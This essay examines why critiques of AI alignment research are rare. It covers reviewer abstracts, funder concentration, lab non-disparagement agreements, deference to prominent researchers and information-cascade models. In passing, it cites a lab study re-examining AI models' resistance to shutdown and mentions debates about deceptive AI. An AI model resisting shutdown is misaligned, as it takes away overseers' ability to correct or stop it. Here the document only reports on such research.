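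NeurIPS has come closest to adopting such a proposal by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track in 2026. Studies must first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and a committee then chooses which ones to present at the conference in Sydney in December. The track accepts successful and failed replications, as well as tests of whether a finding holds in new conditions. A critique that only reinterprets existing results may not fit, but a researcher who re-tests someone else's claim can now get a journal paper and a place at the field's largest conference.

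### Reviewer abstracts and negative results

The Alignment Journal plans to give credit for the review itself with reviewer abstracts, which let a referee publish part of an assessment that would otherwise stay confidential. At ODYSSEY, the founders suggested that an abstract be 150 to 500 words long and help readers decide whether to read the paper. They asked reviewers to describe the paper's weaknesses explicitly instead of calling it weak.

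One of the first reviewer abstracts, signed by the reviewer Rif A. Saurous, concerns *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence*. The paper's own abstract says that general capabilities "emerge abruptly" once a model reaches a certain size. Saurous calls this the paper's most important observation but explains how much it leaves out. The mathematics finds the best way to divide a fixed capacity between circuits for particular tasks and circuits that help with every task. It doesn't model learning, and it ignores how training proceeds and how much data is available. Saurous adds that the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at the threshold, and that nobody yet knows which parameter values are realistic. In a few paragraphs, the reviewer abstract shows readers that the paper's claim is much less than a prediction about real AI systems.

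Authors can ask for changes to a reviewer abstract but can't veto it. If they can't persuade the reviewer or the editor, they may withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes nothing. The founders expected quarrels over the wording at ODYSSEY but had very few. The right to withdraw gives authors some power, because a new journal needs good papers and they can take theirs elsewhere. An editor who wants to keep a paper may press the reviewer for milder wording.

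*An Alignment Journal*, the journal's first announcement, included "paid attributed review" among its main ideas. Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper. If the paper is accepted, the journal plans to publish their names by default, and they can also choose to sign the reviewer abstract. With the editor's permission, they can sign it anonymously instead. The founders think an anonymous signature still gives the abstract some credibility if the journal is known for choosing good reviewers, but an anonymous reviewer has nothing to show an employer.

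Besides refutations, the Alignment Journal invites papers on other negative results, including impossibility theorems and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. Researchers often abandon such attempts without telling anyone, so somebody else may waste months on the same idea. The journal doesn't require strict novelty, but a paper's claim must be one that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. EJT's critique of the coherence theorems would probably qualify, but the critique of min-p probably wouldn't and would have to be submitted to a machine-learning venue.

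### Credit without exposure

Reviewers who want credit for a critique have to let people know they wrote it, and those people may include a future employer or grant-maker who dislikes what it says. The prospect of being named deters some reviewers. In a randomised trial that Susan van Rooyen and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 1999, 35% of reviewers declined to review when asked to be named to the authors, compared with 23% of those who would remain anonymous. Editors saw no important difference in quality between the named and anonymous reviews.

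The Alignment Journal's plan lowers this risk by naming reviewers only when a paper is accepted, which is when its authors have least reason to resent them. But a reviewer who prevents a paper's publication by finding a fatal error gets no public credit. A reviewer who wants the credit, or the $300 for writing the abstract, has a small reason to recommend acceptance. Another tentative rule would let reviewers adapt their comments and post them publicly. That might preserve some useful criticism of rejected papers, but reviewers who posted it would lose their anonymity.

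Publishing reviewers' names lets readers see who missed an obvious mistake in an accepted paper. That may encourage care, though it may also make cautious people decline to review papers they are not sure they fully understand.

A conference could instead reward reviewers without revealing who reviewed what. In another *Position* paper, Zhong (2026) calls reviewing largely thankless and proposes "OpenReview Points", named after the website that many conferences use to handle reviews. A standard review might earn one point, an emergency review two, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer three more. Researchers could spend five points to decline a review assignment, 50 to request another expert opinion on a disputed paper, or 100 for free conference registration. The expert who gave the extra opinion would receive the 50 points.

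At these illustrative rates, somebody who wrote five reviews for each conference and won recognition every time would earn eight points per conference and need 13 conferences to get one free registration. Taking on two disputed papers would earn the same reward much sooner, so the scheme favours the difficult cases where an extra careful reading matters most. Zhong would also deduct points for poor reviews, because the existing penalties are too severe for ordinary carelessness. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, rejected 19 papers in 2025 because people involved in them had been highly irresponsible reviewers, most of whom had abandoned their reviews.

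Points like these would reward reviewers more than they would raise their status, since employers have no reason to care who has earned free registration. A conference could also publish each reviewer's average rating from editors and fellow reviewers, while keeping secret which papers they had reviewed. In a large field, this could show employers who reviews well. The secrecy would protect reviewers less in alignment, where topics have so few experts that authors can often guess who reviewed their papers. Raters would also need a reason to be honest, and employers would have to start considering the ratings.

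### Rewards for finding fault

Credit can also make critics look for the wrong things. A critic who checks ten papers and finds a serious fault in one has helped the readers of all ten, but a refutations track would publish and credit only the one critique. This has some merit because it encourages critics to choose doubtful papers, but it also tempts them to present a modest fault as a fatal one, especially after months of work. The reproducibility track at NeurIPS has less of this problem because it accepts successful replications too, and a reviewer abstract earns its writer the same credit whether it is mostly favourable or mostly critical.

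The proposed track's significance criterion would also encourage critics to choose famous targets, as they already tend to do. Georgia Tech announced a study of a leading immunology journal, which found that up to one citation in 50 was critical and that critical citations were more likely to concern highly read papers. This focus is partly justified, because a mistake in a popular paper misleads more people, but it doesn't help newcomers, who struggle to get any careful critique. Critics in the study tended to work in the same specialism as their targets but at least 150 miles away. They may have avoided quarrels with nearby colleagues, or told them about the mistakes in person.

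A critic who corrects a mistake privately can spare most readers from it, but is left with little to publish. If Nguyen and colleagues had accepted every objection and rewritten their conclusions before the conference, the paper would have been better, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch would have lost most of their example. A critic who needs a publication may therefore do better to wait until the mistake is in print. Conferences and journals could reduce that temptation by stating in the corrected paper who found the error and what changed as a result.

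## The social and financial risks of criticising colleagues, employers and funders

Critics who publish under their own names may get credit, but they may also make enemies. Alignment is a small field, so the person who wrote a flawed paper may be the critic's friend, a likely future employer or an adviser to the foundation that pays the critic's salary. An annoyed author can stop sharing drafts, drop a joint project, write a lukewarm reference or advise a funder against a grant. All of this can happen quietly, so the critic may never learn whether the critique was the reason.

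Researchers have little evidence about how dangerous criticism is, and even a small perceived risk can silence them. Suppose someone lives on a yearly grant of $100,000 and believes that publishing a critique has a 3% chance of losing them the next one. Their expected loss is $3,000, twice what the Alignment Journal proposed to pay for an excellent, early review of a 20-page paper with an abstract, and forum posts are unpaid. If the researcher keeps quiet, they never learn whether the funder would have minded, so the fear can last for years without anyone retaliating.

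### Retaliation on record

The clearest cases come from companies. In October 2023 Helen Toner, a Georgetown University policy researcher and OpenAI board member, published a paper with colleagues that compared OpenAI's conduct on safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her for it, and that senior figures at the company discussed removing her from the board. She lost her seat the next month, but only after the board had dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. At Google in 2020, managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the employees' names from it. She objected, and her employment ended within days. Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

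Critics in other sciences have been sued. Three professors who write Data Colada, a blog that checks research in psychology, published evidence in 2023 that papers by Francesca Gino of Harvard contained falsified data. Gino denied the allegation and sued them and Harvard for $25 million. A judge dismissed the defamation claims a year later, but the professors still had to defend themselves, and supporters raised more than $300,000 towards their legal costs.

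In all three cases the critique threatened somebody's business or reputation. None resembles the technical disagreements on the Alignment Forum, and there seems to be no documented case of an alignment funder cutting someone off for finding a flaw in an argument. This is only mildly reassuring, since a funder who did so would be unlikely to put the reason in writing.

### Who is uncomfortable criticising whom

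Much of the money for alignment research comes from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with donations and careers. In early 2023 Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small non-profit working on forecasting and evaluation, described which groups in the movement hesitate to criticise which others. He relied on his own experience and complaints he had heard, and said he was exploring the problem, not trying to prove it was severe.

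Gooen found that people were least inhibited about criticism in global health. When GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, began its evaluations, its staff were not friends with the people who ran the charities. In work on the long-term future, which includes AI, evaluators and the people they would evaluate go to the same conferences. Gooen saw little public evaluation of organisations there, and even a yearly review he admired mostly highlighted what was good. He did think AI safety researchers were candid about some strategies and research directions. If he was right, criticising an idea is more comfortable than criticising the group spending millions on it.

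People seemed most nervous about funders and senior leaders. There were only a few funders, they appeared to agree on most things, and Gooen thought this might stay true for decades. People who did not know them well could feel that upsetting one would bar them for life from the movement's best jobs. Funders made even Gooen nervous, though he had done some grant-making and knew many of them personally.

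Funders rarely criticise an organisation in public; they just don't fund it. Gooen thought that people with power look like bullies if they answer a weak criticism publicly, yet can easily act on their annoyance in private, and that this combination destroys trust. One commenter objected that a manager's public silence is no sign of discomfort, because someone who can fire an employee gains nothing by criticising them in a post. The same could be said of a funder who can decline a grant. Even so, a rejected applicant can't tell whether the funder disliked the proposal or the applicant's earlier criticism.

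According to Gooen, the people with the best criticisms generally stay quiet, while the loudest critics tend to have less to lose and to know less. Several people had told him new and interesting arguments in person but were reluctant to post them. A philosopher who had often criticised parts of the movement agreed in the comments. He found criticising it stressful, although he thought he came across as confident. He also knew many people who doubted the movement's focus on the distant future but had decided that saying so wasn't smart. He suspected that leaders hear frank objections from colleagues who mostly agree with them, and conclude that everyone feels free to speak.

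One person who read Gooen's draft did not believe discomfort was a problem. Another commenter thought AI safety researchers were more uninterested in criticism than afraid of it. He gave the example of a series of posts by an experienced machine-learning researcher arguing that deceptive AI was unlikely, which had received one or two thoughtful replies at most. Gooen answered that he had written about one of several bottlenecks. His only numbers came from hasty polls of his Twitter followers, which he called very biased. A proper survey would be cheap and could at least show how many alignment researchers had held back a critique and whom they were afraid of.

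### The reception of *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), made the best-known complaint about pressure on critics. Their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk* argued that a "techno-utopian" outlook that few people share dominated the study of these risks, and that decisions about them should be more democratic.

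In a forum post about the paper, Cremer and Kemp said they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Many effective altruists who read drafts disagreed politely and improved the arguments, but others accused the pair of poor scholarship and bad intentions. Some senior scholars tried to stop the paper, mostly because they feared it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest in the field. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether this fear of losing funding was justified.

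Two funders replied under the post. Nick Beckstead, who had recently left Open Philanthropy to run the FTX Foundation, wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, said he was glad they had published and that whoever had warned them did not speak for his organisation. These replies are good reasons to think that the senior scholars misjudged the funders, but they came only after the paper was out, and an applicant cannot check whether a funder keeps such a promise. The FTX Foundation was gone within a year, after the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

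Some readers thought the paper was weak, which is an honest reason to advise against publishing it. Cremer and Kemp observed that reviewers who identified more strongly with effective altruism reacted more negatively. Loyalty could explain this, but so could people's tendency to find criticism of their own views unconvincing.

By the time Cremer wrote *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) for Vox, she had found disagreeing with some of effective altruism's core assumptions "rather exhausting". She pointed out that the movement's donors paid for university institutes, think tanks and some journalism, including a section of Vox, so many of the outsiders who might have criticised it were receiving its money. She had discussed reforms with William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, and offered to help, but said he and his team never followed up. In a forum thread that Griffes (2023)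 started by linking to her article, one reader thought she had legitimate concerns, disliked a few of her jibes, and said it would be a shame if she gave up on the community altogether.

Other critics have had trouble showing that fear suppresses work. When one group that had published a long anonymous critique of the movement was asked for examples, it replied that there were naturally few, because people don't publish what they are afraid to publish. That may be true, but examples would also be scarce if nobody were suppressing anything. The comments under the group's post were better evidence. Several people wrote that they had kept quiet on particular issues for fear of losing funding or access, although they didn't report that anyone had actually retaliated against them.

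### How few funders and employers there are

A researcher has more reason to fear offending a funder when there are few others to ask. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people seeking funding, gives rough amounts for the main donors. The shares below are calculated from its figures.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 72% | $1,000M | 56% |
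| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $350M | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 14% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $30M | 2% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 6% |
| All others listed | $29M | 5% | $50M | 3% |

Many of these amounts are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because one funder passed it to another. The amounts cover AI safety in general, including policy work, and exclude governments' and companies' own spending on research. Still, correcting for these problems seems very unlikely to change Coefficient Giving's position as by far the largest donor. It also finds most of its grantees through its own research rather than through applications, so a critic it had decided to avoid might never receive a rejection.

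Its share should fall in 2026, partly because of money from a foundation that owns a large stake in OpenAI. More money tied to AI companies may follow. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and one forum commenter guessed that they, their staff and sympathetic investors have pledged or intend to donate $100 billion to $200 billion. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding. If the money arrives, researchers who now worry about offending one foundation may start to worry about offending Anthropic.

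It is less clear how many safety researchers work at frontier labs. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 645 full-time technical staff at 70 organisations, of whom 90, or 14%, are at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its compiler estimated the numbers from organisations' websites, and commenters were surprised at how low those for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* reports about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, some 200 of them at OpenAI. Replacing the 90 with 373 would raise the labs' share of the total to about 40%, but the two counts come from different years and probably use different definitions of "safety".

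People in the field often give higher estimates because they count the most skilled researchers more heavily. One person on LessWrong put the labs' share at over half. *Have we already lost*, a post from early 2026, claims that Anthropic alone now has a clear majority, and concludes that the AI safety community doesn't really exist independently of it. These estimates are informal and depend on each writer's opinion of who is skilled. Commenters called the conclusion an exaggeration, though one conceded that outsiders are at a disadvantage in technical work because small models lack most of the behaviour worth studying. An outside critic may therefore need a lab's cooperation even if they don't want its money.

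Conference papers suggest that the field is less dependent on a few employers and funders. Of roughly 2,300 safety papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, 120 included thanks to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), 107 had an author from Google DeepMind, 74 had one from OpenAI and 51 had one from Anthropic. In 2026 only about one paper in six had a known link to any organisation or funder on a list of those devoted to AI safety or prominent in it. A language model chose the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the search for links missed some. But many people who could criticise alignment research evidently work in ordinary university departments and have little to fear from Coefficient Giving, though they also have less reason to read the work closely.

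### Contracts and publication rules

Employees can face written limits on criticism as well as social ones. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. She wrote that even admitting the agreement existed would break it, and that anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned) (quoted in Willison, 2024). These shares were likely worth millions of dollars.

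Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to take back equity. According to Gizmodo, documents that Vox obtained a few days later showed that he and other executives had signed papers containing it. On 23 May the company told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. In a statement quoted by Quartz, it also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release people who had already signed one, unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore describes a release of most former employees, not all. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then.

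As far as anyone knows, OpenAI never took back a critic's equity, but the threat still worked, because few people will risk millions of dollars by trusting a company not to carry it out. When a former employee made only mild remarks about OpenAI, readers couldn't tell whether the person had nothing worse to say or was afraid to say it. Two months later Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own exit agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

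Some former employees did become more outspoken. In April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which may have affected his opinion but also meant that he no longer depended on OpenAI.

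Current employees usually need permission to publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. He said this influenced which projects people started, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company won't release. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises a WIRED report from December 2025 with similar complaints about economic research, such as work on job losses. Some of those who complained to WIRED did so anonymously. The eWeek article also mentions that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who left in 2024, had found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him.

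Such rules can also stop researchers at one lab from criticising another. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, partly because it might look hostile towards a rival. The company disputed that it suppresses such work. By 2026, commenters on *Have we already lost* assumed that the big labs publish some results late and others never. An outsider can't criticise an experiment that nobody has described, and may spend months finding a problem that a lab already knows about.

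The labs publish some research that is inconvenient for them or for other people in the field. The Google DeepMind team that re-examined shutdown resistance criticised an influential safety result, although its conclusion also made the company's model look less alarming. A better sign of openness would be a paper by a lab employee showing that the lab's own safety method works less well than the lab claimed.

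Recent law protects only some kinds of criticism. Since January 2026, California has protected certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to their managers. The law would not normally cover a blog post arguing that a colleague's experiment proves very little.

### What protects a critic

Anonymity is the most obvious protection. In 2023 a group posting as Omega published long critiques of the alignment organisations Redwood Research and Conjecture. The group included two technical safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience. They wrote that they would have liked to sign their names but thought it professionally unwise, and that their criticisms did not depend on who made them. They also warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

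Competent readers can check an anonymous critic's claim that a particular line of a proof is wrong. But if the critic says that an organisation's staff are unhappy or its managers ignore advice, readers have to trust someone whose honesty, record and possible grudges they can't examine. Omega's members reduced this problem a little by describing their experience without giving their names. Like anonymous reviewers, they gave up public credit and still ran some risk of being recognised.

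Critics can also show a draft to the people they are criticising. Omega did this with Conjecture and published Conjecture's response with the critique. The target can correct factual mistakes before publication and is less likely to feel ambushed. This takes at least a week or two and often requires another round of revisions. It also gives an organisation time to prepare a rebuttal or pressure the critic, which matters most if the critic is using their real name and depends on the organisation's goodwill. Cremer and Kemp showed their paper to many readers, and much of the pressure they described came from people who had seen it before publication. Critics who fear retaliation can send the draft from a pseudonymous account or ask someone they trust to pass it on.

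A researcher with several possible funders has less to lose from offending one. In the earlier example, if another donor would replace the lost $100,000 half the time, the expected loss falls from $3,000 to $1,500. But applying to several funders takes time, and different funds sometimes share donors. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, gets some of its first money from Jaan Tallinn, who already finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and from Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving. Manifund gives individuals more independence, because each of its "regrantors" can decide on grants without the others' agreement, but its 234 grants in 2025 totalled only about $6 million.

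Some members of the movement have proposed breaking up the largest funders into smaller independent bodies within three years. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* argues that the money belongs to the donors, who are under no obligation to take the community's advice, and that an attempt to persuade Moskovitz would probably fail. More modestly, a funder could promise in advance that criticism won't count against applicants, and let an outsider inspect a sample of its rejections. Beckstead and Karnofsky made such a promise, but after the fact. The outsider would need access to confidential files, but without some check like this, applicants have to take the funder's word.

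### Critics who did well

Sharp criticism has helped some people's careers. David Thorstad, whose polite paper on self-improving AI got little attention on the forum, also wrote a blog then called *Ineffective Altruism*. Commenting on Gooen's post, he said that effective altruists regularly invited him to speak at their events because of the blog, and that they seemed more open to criticism than many other communities he belonged to, including highly educated ones. But the reaction had sometimes frightened him, and he could not rule out that he would suffer for it one day. At the time he worked at an Oxford institute that the movement's donors supported, so he was in effect criticising his own funders.

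Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. He eventually kept the shares. The episode made him widely known, and he later founded the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* was widely discussed. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, yet it published Celia Ford's article on the field's insularity, which described how much of the field depends on that funder. Transformer disclosed its own connection.

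These people are easy to find because they succeeded. A junior researcher who published one critique, failed to get the next grant and changed careers would not appear in a list like this, and might not know whether the critique contributed to the rejection. Kokotajlo already had a reputation as a forecaster, and Thorstad could expect to find work in a philosophy department. A more informative study would follow a few dozen early-career researchers after their first public critiques, and compare their later grants and jobs with those of similar researchers who had published only new results.

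## Deference to prominent researchers

Deference can keep a junior reader from believing they have found a mistake. They reach a step that doesn't seem to follow, remember that a well-known researcher wrote it, and conclude that they have misunderstood. This differs from fear of retaliation, where a critic believes they have found a mistake but decides not to mention it. Anonymity or a second funder would not help the junior reader, who doesn't think there is anything to report.

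Alex Turner, who finished a doctorate on alignment in 2022, described this habit when he looked back on his mistakes. If a comment by a high-status person confused him, he assumed he was misreading it and skipped the confusing part. It didn't occur to him that the comment might be plainly wrong.

Nobody seems to know how many critiques the field loses this way. *“Prestige Tax”*, the Institute for Classical Dialogue's call for junior staff at AI safety organisations to fill in a survey, lists lack of confidence, worry about wasting a senior colleague's time and risk to one's reputation as separate possible reasons for silence. The institute does not appear to have published any results.

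### When self-doubt is reasonable

A junior reader who thinks they have found an error in a famous researcher's argument is often right to suspect that the mistake is their own. Suppose 5% of the researcher's arguments contain a serious error, and the reader would notice 80% of these errors but also wrongly object to 20% of the sound arguments. Out of 1,000 arguments, the reader would object to 40 of the 50 flawed ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of the 230 objections, or 17%, would be correct. If the arguments came from a newcomer who was wrong 30% of the time, 63% of the same reader's objections would be correct.

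This justifies doubt but not silence, because a 17% chance of a serious error is worth a short question in the comments if many people rely on the argument. If three such readers independently have trouble with the same step, the chance that it is wrong rises to 77%, even though each of them alone has good reason to think it is fine. They will only find this out if they speak up. The calculation assumes that their misreadings are unrelated. A badly written paragraph could confuse all three, but the author would then still learn that it needs rewriting.

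### How a group copies a mistake

In economics, an information cascade occurs when a series of people copy earlier judgements and ignore their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on the idea, which some of its authors helped to introduce in 1992.

Suppose researchers judge in turn whether a result is sound, with both answers equally likely at the start. Each examines the result privately and gets evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each then announces a verdict, knowing the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. If the earlier verdicts and a researcher's own evidence balance out, the researcher goes with their own evidence.

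If the first two people call the result sound, the third can infer that both saw favourable evidence. Even if the third finds an apparent error, those two pieces of evidence outweigh it, so the third also calls the result sound. The fourth learns nothing from this verdict, since the third would have given it either way. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and copies the verdict too, as does everyone afterwards.

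If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third person starts afresh. Copying begins as soon as one side is two verdicts ahead. A pair of people both get it wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both get it right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Otherwise they disagree and the next pair begins again. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5%

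Fifteen people who judged independently and took a majority vote would be wrong only about 5% of the time. The copying group does worse because, on average, only about three and a half people contribute evidence before the copying starts. Adding people to the group hardly helps. When the evidence is right two-thirds of the time, *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) gives even someone who has seen 100 earlier decisions a one in five chance of error.

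| How the group decides | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| In sequence, going by own evidence when it is balanced | 15.5% |
| In sequence, tossing a coin when it is balanced | 25% |
| In sequence, after a first speaker who is right 75% of the time | 25% |
| Majority of 5 independent judges | 16% |
| Majority of 15 independent judges | 5% |

The third row is closest to deference. Bikhchandani and colleagues use "fashion leader" for someone whose evidence others consider better than their own. If everyone knows that the first speaker is right 75% of the time, the second person already has reason to copy, and so does everyone else. The group then does worse than it would with no leader. The leader would have to be right more than 84.5% of the time to improve on a group of equals who are each right 70% of the time.

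It makes sense for each individual to copy others, and a group that copies does about as well as five independent judges while doing less checking. But later readers see a long list of endorsements, such as upvotes and approving citations, and can't tell how few people examined the result. A comment that gives its reasons is much more useful than a bare endorsement, because in the model a group that can see everyone's evidence eventually gets the right answer.

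Cascades are also easy to break in this model. If one person publishes contrary evidence after copying has started, the lead falls from two to one, and the next reader relies on their own evidence again. A single critique of a widely accepted claim can therefore have more influence than its readers might expect.

People also copy each other less than the theory predicts. In one set of laboratory experiments with 40 people deciding in turn, a cascade formed and lasted in only 8 of 116 sequences, although the theory predicts one in almost every sequence. But players in such experiments have little reason to think that those who decided before them are cleverer, while a newcomer to alignment has plenty of reason to think this of prominent researchers.

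### When deference is sound

Nobody can check everything they rely on. In *Deferring*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) argues that for most questions people can identify someone with better judgement than their own. He recommends that people defer if they only need the answer and don't hope to master the subject, or if they are beginners in a field with agreed measures of progress. He deliberately leaves out beginners in fields without such measures, where he is less sure what to recommend.

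Deference works best when the person deferring has little time, the expert has a good track record, and mistakes are found quickly. People in alignment are certainly short of time, but the other two conditions hold for only some of the work. If other teams have repeatedly reproduced a researcher's experiments, readers have good reason to trust the next one. But nobody has a track record on how systems far more capable than today's will behave, and a mistaken argument about them can survive for years. Deference is therefore least reliable for conceptual research.

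titotal's point that unconvinced people mostly go and work on something else matters here too. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post warned against deferring to experts who were selected partly for their beliefs, as those on existential risk probably were. A newcomer who asks ten of them may hear more agreement than the arguments deserve.

Newcomers still have to learn from somebody. The training programme MATS has generally not accepted participants without a mentor, because its staff think that experienced researchers' knowledge helps people become original researchers. Cotton-Barratt suggests that beginners provisionally assume a teacher is right while trying hard to find out why. This seems a good compromise, since a student who can't work out the reason has found a gap in either their own knowledge or the argument.

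### Evidence from the forums

Most of the evidence about deference in the field comes from people's accounts of themselves and their colleagues. TsviBT, who used to research decision theory (the study of how agents should choose), wrote in 2025 that in 2016 he would have justified this work with a chain of reasons about understanding the design of possible AI systems. He now wishes he had first said that he was doing it mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky was. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote much of the field's early work.

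TsviBT also thinks that deference to Yudkowsky led the field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build dangerous AI. Wei Dai, another longtime participant, replied that several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements had looked like obvious mistakes at the time. Dai said he had written posts and comments against them. If so, deference can also lead readers to give too little weight to the critiques that people do write. Both men were judging old decisions with hindsight, though this is less of a concern for Dai because he had objected earlier in writing.

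A doctoral student in AI safety has described how an unproven claim can spread through the field, much as in the cascade. Researchers read a post that makes the claim intuitive and say it is worth looking into. Others hear many people say this and take the claim to be plausible, and eventually people start projects that assume it is true. His example was the belief that a sufficiently advanced AI system trained to imitate humans would probably kill everyone, for which he knew of no peer-reviewed argument. He had a grievance of his own, because the forums had largely ignored one of his papers. He proposed that researchers defer more to peer-reviewed work and to the conventional wisdom of society at large.

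Writers sometimes reject a critique out of deference. A commenter on a draft article about AI reported asking for evidence that a certain trend was increasing. The writer admitted to having little data beyond some surveys, but left the claim unchanged because a senior figure at Anthropic insisted it was true and the writer trusted that person to know the field.

Deference has been studied most systematically in forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were treating one another's forecasts as independent when most of them came from the same ten or so people. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered his survey about whom they deferred to most on this question. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on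 the subject at Open Philanthropy. Each was named at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

Many survey respondents named themselves, but that may not mean deference is limited. One respondent later suspected that they had been too eager to claim a view of their own, when much of it came from spending time with people who deferred to the same few forecasters. The survey also relied on volunteers and asked about forecasts, not about whether respondents had ever talked themselves out of a critique.

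### Experiments on authors' names

Better evidence comes from journals, where researchers can show reviewers the same paper under different names. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper by two of their team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel memorial prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42. A journal editor, also on the team, invited more than 3,300 people to review the paper and received 534 reports.

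Some invitations named an author, which could affect who agreed to review, so the main comparison used 313 reports from people whose invitation named no author. The manuscript they received showed only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither. The team had assigned these versions at random by institution.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
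|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions. The effect was no weaker among more experienced reviewers. The authors never learned who the reviewers were, so no reviewer could gain or lose favor with Smith. Huber and colleagues conclude that reviewers most likely assumed, perhaps unconsciously, that a famous economist's paper was good, which is deference rather than fear.

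An author's record is evidence of a paper's quality, so some difference between the groups would be reasonable. But Smith and Inoua wrote the paper together, and a 42-percentage-point gap in rejections means many reviewers judged it much too harshly or much too leniently. The experiment doesn't show whether reviewers who saw Smith's name overlooked mistakes that the others found. It also used just one paper and an extreme contrast in fame.

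Other studies have found smaller or less certain effects. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate abstracts, and found that the status of the author's country or university had little effect. A university's name may matter less than a Nobel laureate's. Closer to alignment, *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to favour famous authors, top universities and top companies. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer-science conferences and found that newcomers published a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers knew who the authors were, though those conferences may differ in other ways. According to *Metrics and methods in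 the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, controlled experiments are scarce and sometimes contradict each other.

### Hiding names and judging first

The main machine-learning conferences already hide authors' names from reviewers. This works less well in alignment, where many papers appear online before review and a specialist can often guess who wrote them. Huber and colleagues argue that an anonymous manuscript at least lets reviewers avoid finding out. Optional anonymity is weaker. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*, a study of 156,015 submissions to physics journals that encouraged anonymity, found that more prestigious first authors were less likely to choose it. Even compulsory anonymity ends at publication, so it doesn't help a reader who notices a problem later. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, helps forum readers slightly with a setting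 that hides authors' names and scores.

Readers can also form a judgement before they learn what others think. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in order from most junior to most senior, and some American military courts still do something similar. A research group could have everyone write down the weakest step in a paper before discussing it, then hear from the newest member first. This adds almost no work if they were all going to read the paper anyway.

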